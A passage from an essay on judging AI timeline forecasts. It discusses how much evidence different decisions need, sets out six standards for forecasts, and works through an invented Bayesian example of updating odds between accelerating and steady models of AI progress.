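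This argument shows that refusing to forecast is not neutral, but it does not make any particular date more credible. Many decisions don't require an exact date. If credible forecasts of the chance of automation within ten years range from 3% to 40%, all of them justify the contingency plan. A programme that cost $2 billion and prevented the same losses would be justified only if the chance were above 20%, so some of the forecasts would support it and others would not. Better evidence would therefore be far more useful for deciding on the programme than on the contingency plan.

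A forecast needs the least evidence when it is used to choose a research topic. If the conjecture is wrong, the main loss is the researchers' time, and the research may reveal the mistake. A reasoned argument that gives the conjecture a modest probability can be enough. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, argues that waiting for expert consensus could take too long, since no established field studies the question. He compares the situation to a faster version of climate change that begins before climate science exists.

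A reversible plan can rest on a rough date, but it needs a measurable sign of whether that date is getting closer or further away, so that people know when to expand the plan and when to stop. For example, a company might prepare to move staff to new work if AI agents reach a stated level of reliability, and drop the plan if they have not reached it in three years.

Laws that impose large sacrifices need the strongest public case. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of AI risk to justify measures such as restrictions on the open release of AI models, because the government would be imposing large sacrifices on people who could reasonably reject its grounds. They accept the use of such forecasts in research and private decisions, but put the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions. One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's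 own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim does need evidence too. A government may still owe a fuller explanation for limiting people's freedom than for leaving them alone, but inaction can also be dangerous, since some harms may be irreversible by the time the evidence is strong.

Legislators can rely less on a forecast if they write a law whose duties take effect when a measured quantity crosses a stated level. The law can then work without a correct date, as long as it has a good measure and enough warning time.

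### A short list of standards

The failures of past forecasts suggest six standards. Forecasts based on judgement can meet them as well as forecasts from fitted models can, if the forecaster describes rival explanations instead of rival curves and publishes reasons and evidence instead of code.

1. Define the event so that people who disagree about the future would agree on whether it had happened. Otherwise a forecaster can rescue a failed date by changing what it meant.
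2. Justify the proxy with evidence that it changes along with the event. Pedersen's count of papers on emergence had no such support.
3. Compare rival curves on the same scale of errors, with an allowance for extra parameters and a check on withheld data. Curves that fit the past equally well can give dates decades apart, or no date at all.
4. Publish the data and code. Outsiders found the errors in Valentin2026's hyperbola and the *AI 2027* model because they could inspect the calculations. *The insularity critique of climate science* includes the complaint that climate scientists were slow to learn this practice from economists and medical researchers.
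5. Vary each important assumption, including the shape of the curve, and show how far the date moves. The margins published with fitted dates usually leave this out.
6. Make interim predictions that could fail, with probabilities stated in advance. People otherwise have to wait for the final date to learn anything, and by then the forecast is of no use to them.

How many of these standards a forecast must meet depends on the decision it informs. A researcher looking for a topic might accept a defined event and a plausible mechanism, while a legislature considering an expensive restriction should ask for all six, though the date may still be wrong even if the forecast meets them.

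### How an interim test changes the odds

In this invented example, a forecaster starts with 1-to-1 odds between two models of AI progress, one with accelerating growth and one with steady growth. Before a new AI system takes a test, the accelerating model gives a 0.6 probability that it will score above 50%, and the steady model gives 0.1. The system then scores 55%.

The forecaster updates the odds by multiplying them by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.6/0.1. The odds become 6 to 1 in favour of acceleration, a probability of about 86% if one of the two models is right. If the system had scored 45%, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.9, giving odds of 4 to 9 and lowering the probability of acceleration to about 31%.

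If both models give a 0.5 probability of a score above 50%, the ratio of their probabilities is 1, so the odds stay even whether or not the score exceeds 50%. Supporters of each model could point to a correct prediction, but even ten such predictions would leave the odds at 1 to 1. METR's February 2026 measurement came close to this case for the two curves in the *AI 2027* model.

Evidence can also greatly raise the odds of the accelerating model and still leave the date uncertain. Suppose two versions of the model give the same probability to every result before 2028, but one puts the singularity in 2032 and the other in 2050. Results before 2028 could then make acceleration almost certain without favouring either date.
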